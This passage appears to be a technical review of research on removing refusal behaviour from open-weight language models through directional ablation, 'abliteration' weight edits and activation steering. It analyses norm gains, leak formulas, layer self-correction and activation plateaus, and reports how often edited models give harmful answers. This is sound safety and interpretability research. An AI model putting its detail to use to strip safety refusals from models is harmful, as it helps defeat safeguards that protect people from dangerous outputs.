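"None" means the theory does not predict a sign. The zeros for s and depth assume small edits and ReLU blocks. They refer only to the total size of the disturbance, which can stay the same while its direction changes. The plus signs for ablation in the same rows represent an effect that is weak when the writes are random and stronger when they point the same way along r.

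If two input-norm models lose different amounts of refusal under edits of equal relative strength, the difference must come from the gains, from how later layers respond, or from how each model learned to refuse.

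## Two exact calculations of how a norm gain changes an edit

Signal-propagation theory's predictions assume random weights or small edits, but in two places simple algebra gives the exact effect of an edit on a trained model. The first is the end of the network, where only a norm and a matrix lie between the residual stream and the token scores. The second is the output norm, which lies between the matrices that a weight edit changes and the residual stream. In both places, the norm's gain multiplies the refusal direction coordinate by coordinate.

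### Ablation after the last layer

After the last layer, the model applies one more RMSNorm and multiplies the result by a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If G is the matrix with the final gains on its diagonal, the token scores are

z(x) = W_U G x / RMS(x)

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) calculates what directional ablation does at this point. No later sublayer takes the edited stream as input, so the edit can affect the rest of an answer only through the token the model picks.

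Matrix multiplication is linear, so ablation changes the product W_U G x to

W_U G (x − r(rᵀx)) = W_U G x − (rᵀx) W_U G r

The last term is a number, rᵀx, times a fixed vector, f = W_U G r. This vector has one entry for each token and is the same for every prompt. Let c be the cosine between the stream and r. Since RMS(x) is ‖x‖/√d, dividing rᵀx by RMS(x) gives √d · c. The model in fact divides by the root-mean-square size of the ablated stream, which is smaller, because ablation shortens the stream to ‖x‖√(1 − c²). The new scores are therefore

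z(x − r(rᵀx)) = (z(x) − √d · c · f) / √(1 − c²)

The denominator is positive and the same for every token, so dividing by it doesn't change the order of the scores. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, ablation has exactly the same effect as subtracting √d · c · f from the scores. The denominator also widens the gaps between scores, by 15% at c = 0.5, which makes the choice less random if the model samples its tokens. Gemma 2 then applies a function that compresses large scores, but this also preserves their order. Dang and Ngo verified their proofs by computer, using the language Lean.

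The length of the stream has dropped out, as the rescaling argument predicts. The same steps work for additive steering, which Dang and Ngo do not analyse:

z(x + αr) = (‖x‖ / ‖x + αr‖) (z(x) + √d · (α/‖x‖) · f)

Steering shifts the scores along the same vector f, in proportion to its relative strength, α/‖x‖.

The gains help determine which tokens' scores change most. Suppose a model has two coordinates and two tokens, and each token's score depends on one coordinate. If r = (1, 1)/√2 and the gains are equal, both entries of f are equal, so ablation cannot change which token scores higher. With gains of 2 and 0.5, f is (1.41, 0.35), so the first token's score moves four times as far as the second's.

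But only the product W_U G appears in the formula. Multiplying each column of W_U by its gain and then setting every gain to 1 leaves the model's outputs and f unchanged. A large final gain along r therefore can't predict fragility unless the measurement includes W_U. The matrices that follow each input norm can absorb its gains in the same way, so any test of the gain hypothesis that uses only input-norm gains has the same problem.

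In real models, f often has an obvious meaning. On harmful prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, Dang and Ngo found that subtracting f lowered the scores of "I" and "Sorry" most and raised the score of "Sure". In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the scores of "I" and "cannot" and raised those of "Here" and "The". Such an edit changes the scores of words that open a refusal, but may not change the model's assessment of the request. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions too close to those of tokens such as "I" or "As", because removing them would only prevent the model from producing those words.

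Dang and Ngo checked the formula against running models by using it to predict the first token of each answer from stored activations. The prediction was right for 96.1% of prompts overall, and for at least 96.3% in seven of the eight models, but for only 82.1% in the eighth, Gemma-2-9B. They link this shortfall to answers that avoid an opening refusal but deflect the request later. Later deflection cannot explain a mismatch in the first token, and a small numerical difference between the stored activations and those in the running model seems more likely.

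### The component that all final states share

The size of the shift depends on c, which includes everything the stream has along r, regardless of its source. Khemais (2026) proves a general version of this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Ablating a component changes the model's decision in proportion to its full value on that prompt, while replacing it with its value on another prompt changes the decision in proportion to the difference between the two values. Neither effect limits the size of the other.

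This matters because the final states of a language model have a large component in common, even when the prompts have nothing to do with each other. In the three models where Dang and Ngo measured it, the average direction of the harmless states had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average of all states. If m is the unit vector along this shared direction, the overlap of the refusal direction with it is

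ω = |rᵀm|

The average cosine between harmless states and r is then, in magnitude, ω times their average cosine with m. Ablation therefore has no effect on harmless prompts on average if there is no overlap, but shifts the scores on every prompt if the overlap is large.

Llama-3.2-3B has an overlap of 0.44, and its refusal direction points partly against the shared component. The average c was 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones. With 3,072 coordinates, √d is about 55, so ablation subtracts about 18 times f on harmful prompts and adds about 16 times f on harmless ones. The edit is almost as strong on harmless prompts, but in the opposite direction. Where f favours words like "I" and "cannot", as it does in Llama-3.1-8B, ablation makes the model slightly more likely to start its answer to a harmless prompt with the words of a refusal.

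Ablation changed the top-scoring first token on only 8% of harmful prompts, and 86% of the answers still opened with a refusal. Dang and Ngo attribute this weak effect to dilution. Since r has length 1, the more of it lies along the shared direction, the less is left to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But with an overlap of 0.44, the distinguishing part still has √(1 − 0.44²), or 90%, of the length. Cancellation probably matters more. If a harmful state has a cosine of 0.5 with m, the shared component contributes −0.44 × 0.5 = −0.22 to c, which offsets much of the positive contribution from the rest.

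Gemma-2-9B has a similar overlap, 0.47, but in this model r points partly along the shared component. The average c was 0.68 on harmful prompts and 0.44 on harmless ones, so ablation shifts the scores strongly on both. Dang and Ngo compare the shift with the natural spread of the scores in a collapse index:

β = √d · |c| · σ_f / σ_z

Here σ_f and σ_z are the standard deviations, over the vocabulary, of the entries of f and of the model's original scores. If β is small, the original ranking mostly stays the same. If β reaches about 1, the shift affects the scores as much as the prompt does, and because f never changes, the same few tokens can repeatedly score highest. In Gemma-2-9B, β averaged 1.03 on harmful prompts, and half the answers degenerated into repetition such as "Here Here Here". The tokens whose scores rose most in this model were meaningless fragments, including "AnchorStyles"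 and "EconPapers".

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, reported that ablation made one recurrent language model produce nonsense. Their explanation was that nothing guarantees an ablated state lies in a meaningful region. The score formula makes this more specific, at least after the last layer, by giving which tokens will dominate the output and at roughly what strength.

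### Tests on eight models

Dang and Ngo tested the analysis on four Qwen, two Llama and two Gemma 2 chat models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated each model's refusal direction from six different samples of prompts, then ran the edited models on 240 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. They counted an answer as degenerate if it was so repetitive that a standard compression program shrank it to less than a fifth of its size. The table shows the results of standard directional ablation. The harmful answers in its last column exclude degenerate text.

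| Model | Layers | Overlap ω | First token changed, harmful prompts | Collapse index β, harmful prompts | Degenerate answers | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.02 | 68% | 0.29 | 3% | 24% → 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.03 | 96% | 0.57 | 0% | 2% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.04 | 89% | 0.47 | 0% | 12% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.42 | 0% | 7% → 39% |
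| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.32 | 98% | 0.90 | 1% | 2% → 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.33 | 46% | 0.42 | 0% | 9% → 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.44 | 8% | 0.31 | 0% | 7% → 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.47 | 98% | 1.03 | 50% | 2% → 14% |

The overlap, the share of changed first tokens and the collapse index are all computed from stored activations and the model's weights, without generating text. The share of changed first tokens correctly identifies the two Llama models as those on which the edit has the least immediate effect, but it does not predict compliance. In Qwen3-4B, the edit changed the first token on 96% of harmful prompts, but the model gave harmful answers to only 7% of them.

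The overlap also does not indicate which way a model will fail. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B have nearly the same overlap but fail in opposite ways. The sign of rᵀm, which the overlap discards, explains the difference. The shared component cancels part of the edit's effect in one model and adds to it in the other.

Dang and Ngo assessed the measures mainly by comparing the standard edit with a modified one. Ranking the models by overlap gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many more harmless answers the standard edit changed than the modified one (rank correlation 0.98). The share of first tokens changed predicted how much less refusal the standard edit removed than the modified one (correlation −0.95), but this correlation depends heavily on the two Llama models, the only ones with a share below 60%.

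For their strictest test, they recorded predictions for five models before any of the models had generated text. They count four of the five as correct, which is generous because they had labelled Llama-3.2-3B as a model whose text would collapse, and its rate of degenerate answers rounds to zero. The three clear successes were all Qwen models, where they had predicted that the modified edit would make little difference. Their prediction that the standard edit would be too weak in Gemma-2-2B was wrong.

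The collapse index exceeded 1 in six of 144 combinations of eight models, three versions of the edit and six prompt samples, and those were the six that collapsed. But all six were Gemma-2-9B under the standard edit, so this is very little evidence that the index works as a warning. The threshold is also less sharp than these results suggest. Gemma-2-9B at three-quarters of full strength had an index of about 0.77 and 20% degenerate answers, whereas Gemma-2-2B at full strength had an index of 0.90 and only 1% degenerate answers.

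The overlap does not follow the architecture closely. All six Qwen and Llama models have input norms only, yet the overlap is at most 0.13 in the Qwen models and at least 0.33 in the Llama ones. Across the eight models, the correlation between overlap and number of layers is only about 0.3. Within Qwen2.5-3B, with the same layers and gains, the overlap was 0.13 for refusal but 0.33 for a direction representing happiness. The overlap therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the model, so architecture alone cannot determine it.

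The results also show that a study could easily misjudge a model's fragility. Dang and Ngo used two standard classifiers to judge whether answers were harmful. One classifier labelled 2% of 120 degenerate answers from Gemma-2-9B as harmful, and the other labelled 98%. Gemma-2-9B would rank as the second most fragile of the eight models by the second classifier's raw scores, but it ranks sixth when degenerate answers count as failures.

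Capability tests can also understate how much an edit changes a model. The edit substantially changed 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to harmless requests but changed its MMLU score by only 0.7 points. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can keep its score as long as the right letter still ranks above the other three. But the changed answers were not clearly worse. A language model that compared them with the originals had almost no overall preference.

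The calculation covers only edits at the last layer, with no layers after it, and no formula of this kind exists for edits at earlier layers. Even with a last-layer edit, refusal can return after the opening words. In a version of the edit that did not garble the text, Gemma-2-9B usually stopped opening with a refusal but went on to deflect the request in 116 of 240 answers.

Dang and Ngo found a similar limit when they applied the method to happiness, sadness, anger and fear in stories. The number of emotional words fell by 17% on average, but the share of stories that a language model judged to express the emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Last-layer ablation can change a behaviour that depends on a few tokens, but it has much less effect on one spread through a whole text.

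### How an output norm undoes part of a weight edit

A weight edit removes r from the output of each matrix that writes to the stream. Khemais notes that removing a direction from an attention head's output matrix deletes exactly one term of what the head writes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls ablation and the corresponding weight edit "mathematically identical in effect" and uses them interchangeably. Both statements are correct when the matrix's output goes straight into the stream.

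With an output norm, it does not. Let u be the output of an edited matrix, so that rᵀu = 0. The model normalizes u and multiplies it by the gains, and the write is

y = g ⊙ u / RMS(u)

Its component along r is

rᵀy = Σ rᵢ gᵢ uᵢ / RMS(u) = (g ⊙ r)ᵀu / RMS(u)

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study of weight edits that remove refusal, informally called abliteration, gives this formula. If all the gains are equal, their common value factors out of the sum and leaves a multiple of rᵀu, which is zero. If the gains differ, they weight the sum's positive and negative terms differently, so the terms generally no longer cancel and part of the removed direction returns.

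Unequal norm gains can give an edited output a component along r that it lacked before the norm. For example, let r = (1, 1)/√2, let the edited output be u = (1, −1), and let the gains be g = (2, 1). The component of u along r is zero because 1 and −1 cancel. RMS(u) is 1, so dividing by it leaves u unchanged, and the gains then turn u into the write (2, −1). This write has length √5, about 2.24, and its component along r is (2 − 1)/√2, about 0.71. If both gains were 1.5, the write would be (1.5, −1.5), with no component along r.

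The leak can also be negative. Suppose the matrix output before the edit is (1, 2). The gains of 2 and 1 make both coordinates equal, so the original write points along r, with a component of about 1.79. The edit subtracts 1.5 from each coordinate and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The norm doubles this to (−1, 1), and the gains turn it into (−2, 1), whose component along r is −0.71. The weight edit overshoots, so the sublayer now pushes the stream away from r.

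An output norm also scales up what remains after an edit, even when its gains are equal. In the same example, the edit shortened the matrix output from 2.24 to 0.71, but the norm scaled it back up. In a model with input norms only, removing r from an output that lies mostly along r leaves a small write. With an output norm, any nonzero remainder is enlarged to normal size, even if it was a minor part of the original output.

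*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirms the underlying algebra in a real model, though it did not test weight edits. It studied how sublayers contribute to a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In Gemma 2, as in Olmo models, the sublayers' writes added up to the change in the stream only when measured after the output norm. Multiplying the truth direction by the gains, as in the leak formula, reproduced the measured differences between writes on true and false statements to within one part in a million.

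### How large the leak can be

A bound on the leak follows from its formula. Let ḡ = Σ gᵢrᵢ² be the average gain, where each coordinate counts in proportion to the square of r there. Then g ⊙ r splits into ḡr and a remainder q at right angles to r. The length of q is the standard deviation of the gains with the same weights, σ. Since u has no component along r, the ḡr part contributes nothing, and

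leak = √d · σ · cos(q, u)

The size of the leak therefore cannot exceed √d · σ. In the two-coordinate example, σ is 0.5, so the limit is √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. The example reaches this limit because, with only two coordinates, any vector at right angles to r must lie along q.

In a real model, u has thousands of directions available. At a width of 5,120, as in the larger OLMo 2 models, and with illustrative values of ḡ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the leak is typically about 0.5 in a write of length 80 if u is unrelated to q. Before the edit, an output with a cosine of 0.1 to r would typically contribute about 7.2 along r. The edit would remove about 93% of this, so the leak would hardly matter.

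The result changes if u tends to point along q. With a cosine of 0.1 between them, the leak is 3.6, half the original contribution. If all 128 writes of a 64-layer model leaked this much with the same sign and were otherwise random, the final stream would have a cosine of about 0.45 with r. Trained sublayers could plausibly behave this way, because training that rewards a larger component along r tends to push matrix outputs along g ⊙ r, which includes q. But the leak was negative in the earlier case where the write pointed exactly along r, so theory alone does not determine the sign.

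How widely learned gains vary is also unknown. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) examined the stored gains of five small models and found that up to 345 of 2,048 coordinates in a single norm had exactly the same gain, but no two coordinates matched in every norm. In Llama 2 7B, *LayerRoPE* found that the gains of about 99% of coordinates followed nearly the same curve from layer to layer, while a few stayed near zero throughout. These models have only input norms. Their gains are unequal, but the large differences may be confined to a few coordinates.

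For models with output norms, Young reports that many gains are near zero. This suggests a wider spread of gains and a larger leak, but the coordinates with near-zero gains may add little to the leak. If a coordinate's gains are near zero in every layer, no sublayer can write much to it, so r is probably small there and the coordinate gets little weight in σ. Young tested a gain-corrected edit on released models but did not measure the leak in running models.

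Directional ablation on the stream itself has no such leak, because it acts after the output norm and sets rᵀx to zero whatever that norm's gains are. The next input norm has its own gains, so its output can again have a component along r. This doesn't undo the ablation, because any two streams that differed only along r are now identical, and every later sublayer receives the same input from both.

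A model with output norms can therefore keep refusing after a weight edit but lose its refusals under directional ablation. A study that applied only weight edits to Llama 3 and OLMo 2 could find OLMo 2 more robust just because the edit removed less of the direction from it. The formula gives the component left along r, not the refusal rate, so it can't be used to predict how often this happens.

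## How trained layers respond to a disturbed activation

Most edits to refusal act in the middle of a trained model, so their effect depends on how the remaining layers respond. Several groups have measured this response by changing the residual stream at one layer and recording what later layers do.

### Adjacent layers partly reverse each other

Patrawala and colleagues first ran undisturbed models from seven open-weight families on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles (the WikiText dataset) and averaged the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers to the stream. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers' contributions pointed partly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and the lowest values near −0.4. If each layer only added information, the contributions should point in unrelated or similar directions. Layers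 further apart did not oppose each other. The opposition between adjacent layers was clearest in the first two-thirds of each model, and it was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

If the contributions of two adjacent layers have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the second cancels a fifth of the first, and a cosine of −0.4 means that it cancels two-fifths.

Chance is unlikely to explain the negative cosines between adjacent layers' contributions. The cosine between two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Real contributions vary less freely than random vectors, because 500 to 800 dimensions account for 80% of their variance in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where the pattern is strongest. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared adjacent layers on different tokens, where neither layer could be responding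 to the other. The standard deviation rose to 0.033, but a cosine of −0.1 is still three standard deviations below zero. They counted any pair at or below −0.1 as a correction.

The number of corrections depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6 corrections and a line break 12.4. Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, and each extra 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers correct each other more when a token's meaning depends on earlier text. The word "assistant", which comes just before the answer in Llama's chat format, averaged 12.2. Many studies measure the refusal direction at or near this point in the prompt, so they may be measuring it where corrections are especially frequent.

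MLPs do most of the reversing. Their outputs opposed those of both the previous MLP and the preceding attention sublayer. The outputs of attention sublayers opposed those of earlier MLPs but tended to align with one another.

The pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through, appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it similarly, although these checks used only one passage of about 500 tokens. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse, comes after pretraining, so it cannot have created the pattern.

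### How the correction changes with the disturbance

Opposing contributions could have a common cause, without one layer responding to the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution and watched the next layer. Where that layer would normally read x_i + c_i, they gave it

x_i + (1 + m) c_i

with m between −1 and 1. At m = 1 the earlier contribution is twice its normal size, and at m = −1 it is missing. As m rose, the next layer's output turned against c_i almost linearly. When c_i was missing, the next layer often wrote in the direction of c_i instead, which partly replaced it, as in self-repair.

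The correction weakened for larger disturbances. The study's main text puts the start of this decline just beyond a doubling, but the appendix puts it beyond m = 2, which is a tripling. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the mechanism saturates.

Normalization guarantees some limit of this kind. When m is very large, a sublayer behind an input norm receives approximately Norm(c_i), so raising m further has almost no effect. An output norm limits the length of the write directly. In all three current designs, a layer's write therefore has a maximum length, while an edit can be any length. A write of length 10 could cancel all of an edit of length 10, but at most a tenth of an edit of length 100.

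To describe small disturbances in more detail, Patrawala and colleagues took the symmetric part of the layer's Jacobian J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, which has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If a disturbance lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies its component in that direction by 1 + λ. The layer therefore cancels that component if λ = −1, leaves it unchanged if λ = 0, and enlarges it by half if λ = 0.5.

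In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. The layer's average effect on a random direction depends on the eigenvalues' sizes as well as their signs, so this majority doesn't mean that the layer shrinks most disturbances. For example, if 3,000 eigenvalues were −0.01 and the other 1,096 were 0.5, the layer would enlarge the component along a random direction by about 13% on average.

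For the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer had written most, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 in pairs of layers with a correction. The second layer was cancelling some parts of the earlier contribution and strengthening others. In pairs without a correction, the eigenvalues had a single peak at zero. But these 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the earlier contribution's variance, and the Jacobian had an error of about 5% even for disturbances below a tenth of the earlier contribution.

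Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. They did not test this idea or measure the response along a refusal direction. If the response there resembled an eigenvalue near −1, the next layer would remove most of a small edit along that direction, but if it resembled 0.5, the next layer would strengthen the edit.

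### Normalization as a possible cause

A sublayer behind an input norm cannot respond to the stream's length, so when the stream is long, its write could be too small relative to the others. Training might compensate by making sublayers write too much and later ones remove the excess. If this were the main cause of the pattern, an output norm should weaken it by making the stream's length more predictable, and models without input norms should show little of it.

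Patrawala and colleagues found neither effect:

| Models | Placement of norms | Do adjacent layers reverse each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2, OLMo, first Gemma | Input | Yes |
| Gemma 2 | Input and output | Yes, more strongly than in the first Gemma |
| OLMo 2 | Output | Yes |
| GPT-2, Phi | Input | No |

An input norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern. Learned gains are not necessary either, because the original OLMo models normalize without them, as *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) notes in a comparison of model designs. The Jacobian results also count against the explanation, since a layer that only removed excess length would shrink the whole earlier contribution instead of cancelling some parts and strengthening others.

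This is good evidence that RMSNorm is not the main cause, but norms could still affect how strong the pattern is. Gemma 2's output norms may have strengthened it, although the two Gemma generations also differ in their training. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern because of dropout, a training method that randomly sets some outputs to zero. They did not test this by training a model with and without dropout.

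Everett's evidence that trained layers amplify a disturbance more than random layers do came from two GPT-2 models. It may not apply to Llama, Gemma or OLMo because adjacent layers in those models, unlike in GPT-2, partly cancel each other's contributions.

### Does correction explain why steering needs large strengths?

Additive steering sometimes works only at strengths far outside a model's normal range, up to ten times a feature's highest observed value in work cited by Patrawala and colleagues. They conjecture that an edit works only if it is too large for the next layers to reverse, but they did not steer a model's behaviour in any of their experiments.

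The average correction is too small to explain a factor of ten. If the next layer cancels 20 to 40% of an edit, making the edit 1.25 to 1.67 times as strong compensates for the loss. Correction could explain more only if the edit lay mostly along directions that the next layer cancels almost completely.

The conjecture also predicts that models without the pattern respond to weaker edits. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, provide a rough check. They appended harm-related words to prompts in eight models, which raised the refusal rate, and measured the average shift these words caused in the stream. They then subtracted a fixed multiple of each model's own shift. This removed 92% of the added refusal in Phi-4-mini but only 41% in a Llama 3.2 model, as the conjecture predicts. But it also removed 92% in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which counts against the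 conjecture if Qwen3.5 shares the pattern found in the earlier Qwen2 family. The edit also acted late in each model, past most of the layers where correction is strongest, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

### Stable regions

Weak edits may instead fail because they are too small to reach the point where the model's output changes. Trained models often respond very little to a small disturbance, then change their output abruptly as the disturbance grows.

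In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) turned the residual stream towards random directions early in the smallest GPT-2 model, keeping the stream's length fixed. The predictions barely changed until the stream had turned by about 40 degrees, a flat stretch they called an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic statistics, the predictions began to change immediately. An added vector at right angles to the stream needs a relative strength of tan 40°, or about 0.84, to turn it by 40 degrees, so an edit of relative strength 0.5, as in the earlier example, would fall inside such a plateau.

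Janiak and colleagues studied the same behaviour between pairs of prompts. They replaced the residual stream after the first layer with a blend of the activations from two prompts and gradually changed the proportions. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed close to one prompt's result, jumped, and then stayed close to the other's. They called the ranges where the output barely changed stable regions. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly, and the jumps became sharper as training progressed. Larger models in the OLMo and Qwen2 families also had sharper jumps.

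They report similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They don't say which generation of Gemma they tested, so the exception can't be attributed to output norms. Later work did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced how the plateaus form in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundaries between them. The number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed while varying the residual stream, but fixing the attention outputs changed little.

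For the depth hypothesis, this implies that more layers after an edit would make a weak edit less effective but make the change more sudden once the edit is strong enough. Depth would then not have a single effect on fragility. But the experiment varied the number of layers crossed within one model, which is different from training a deeper model. Size can also matter without a change in depth. Janiak and colleagues found sharper boundaries in larger Qwen2 models, and the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions both have 28 layers.

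Shinkle and Heimersheim also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced layer normalization with a linear operation and then trained the model further. The curves were almost identical, so plateaus don't require normalization. Normalization may still contribute to them in ordinary models, because the residual stream vector gets shorter near a plateau's boundary and normalization therefore enlarges changes there. The altered model had also learned its plateaus with normalization in place, and its MLPs could have taken over that function during the further training.

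GPT-2 has plateaus, but its adjacent layers do not reverse each other. The two phenomena are therefore at least partly separate, even though MLPs are central to both.

In the most recent work, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) extend these findings to a wider range of architectures, testing Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 models. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how fast the output of a group of layers moved in response. In all three families, the layers pulled points near a real activation closer together and stretched the space around them. Finlayson and colleagues call the compressed areas basins.

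A barrier of stretched space usually separated two real activations, but artificial activations with the same mean and covariance tended to share one basin. The barrier was higher for a real pair than for an artificial pair in about 94 to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. OLMo 3 normalizes only the outputs of its sublayers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 3 normalize the inputs. Basins therefore form under either placement, but the study does not compare how far an edit must move an activation to leave its basin in each design.

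### Random directions and refusal

The width of a plateau depends on the direction of the disturbance, so the width measured along a behaviour direction means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is a disturbance of the same length in a random direction, and there are several ways to choose that direction.

Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Both directions were differences between a target and the current activation, so moving along either also removed part of the current activation. With new directions that avoided this, real and random differences had nearly the same effect, provided the random activations had the covariance of real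 ones. Directions drawn uniformly at random had much less effect, so a study that uses only these for comparison can make an ordinary direction's effect look unusual. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying he had become less confident in its result.

Removing something from the stream may also be more disruptive than adding the same amount. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier finding by Lindsey that ablating a sparse autoencoder feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it did. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into recurring components. The two changes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the Jacobian would predict effects of equal size. If refusal behaves the same way, ablation could have a larger effect than additive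 steering of the same length.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a stricter set of controls. They took 33 directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and language, and turned the stream along pairs of them and along mixtures of the two. Let a and b be the sizes of the push along two directions, each divided by the size at which that direction alone ends the plateau. They modelled the plateau's edge as

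aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If the model responds to the two directions as it does to any others, p is 2 and an equal mixture of them ends the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture must be larger to end it. The median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. It was also 2.02 for differences between averaged activations on random prompts, which have realistic statistics but no shared concept.

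The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a single concept direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the difference as a sign that models suppress noise while preserving meaningful features, though they say plateaus could have other causes. Values of p above 2 also appeared in five other models, all without output norms, so the difference does not seem to depend on Gemma 2's output norms.

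| Study | Direction of the disturbance | Random directions of equal size? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrawala and colleagues | Previous layer's contribution | No | No |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Towards another real activation | Yes, but with a flawed comparison | No |
| Lee and Heimersheim | Sparse autoencoder features and errors | Yes | No |
| Janiak and colleagues | Towards another prompt's activation | No | No |
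| Shinkle and Heimersheim | Towards another prompt's activation | No | No |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Concepts | Yes | No |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Refusal and language | Only as a second axis in the refusal maps | Yes, in one model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shift caused by harm-related words | Yes | Yes, in eight models |

Finlayson and colleagues mapped the space around the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct as it answered a harmless question and refused a harmful one. Along the refusal direction, many tokens had two basins, one containing the activations from the harmless answer and the other containing those from the refusal. When they moved the first token of the harmless answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and later tokens mostly stayed in that basin without further steering. This fits the idea of a threshold for refusal, but the illustration uses only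 two prompts and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest control for refusal. Random directions of the same length as their harm-word shift changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. Subtracting the shift lowered the rate by 9 to 28 points, depending on the model, and adding it raised the rate by 4 to 39. They then lengthened the random vectors by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until these changed the models' predictions on harmless prompts as much as the harm-word shift did. The longer vectors still affected refusal less. Matching the directions by their effect on predictions also addresses the problem of random directions that are too weak.

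In every model, an edit of half the size had a smaller effect on refusal. The boundary between refusing and complying can still be abrupt for each prompt, because the average refusal rate changes smoothly if prompts cross their boundaries at different edit strengths. A smooth curve for a whole model therefore can't show whether it has a threshold. Two models with equally sharp boundaries can also have very different curves if their prompts start at different distances from those boundaries.

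## Self-repair after ablation and the share due to normalization

When researchers remove a component from a language model, the model often loses less performance than the component seemed to contribute. This is called self-repair, and a model that compensates for an edit this way will look robust to it. Part of self-repair comes from normalization and would occur even if no later component changed its output.

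### Passive and active compensation

Suppose the final residual stream has two coordinates, (6, 8), and a token's score is the first coordinate divided by the stream's length. (A real RMSNorm also multiplies by √d and the gains, which would not affect the comparison.) The length is 10, so the score is 0.6. One attention head added (3, 2) to the stream, contributing 3/10, or 0.3, to the score, so removing it should leave a score of 0.3.

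Without the head's write, the stream is (3, 6), with length 6.7, and the score is 3/6.7, or 0.45. The loss is about half of what was expected. This is passive compensation, in which the other writes are unchanged but each counts for about 1.5 times as much, because the norm now divides them by 6.7 instead of 10. If the head had written (3, 4), which points the same way as the whole stream, removing it would not have changed the score.

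In active compensation, later components change what they write. A later component may add more, or it may stop opposing the ablated component. For example, if a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

A behaviour can also survive an ablation with no compensation of either kind. If three components each add 1 to a score, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 1.5, removing one component leaves a score of 2 and the model still refuses. Khemais proves more generally that such redundancy can mislead, by constructing cases where changing any one component reverses the model's decision but removing any one does not. A refusal that persists after an edit is therefore not enough to show self-repair.

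### The Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about one person giving something to another. When they removed the attention heads that supplied the right name, other heads partly took over. The researchers suspected that training with dropout had led the model to develop these backup heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one sublayer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later sublayer contributed to the score of the token the model had originally favoured. They held the final norm's divisor fixed in these calculations to detect active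 compensation.

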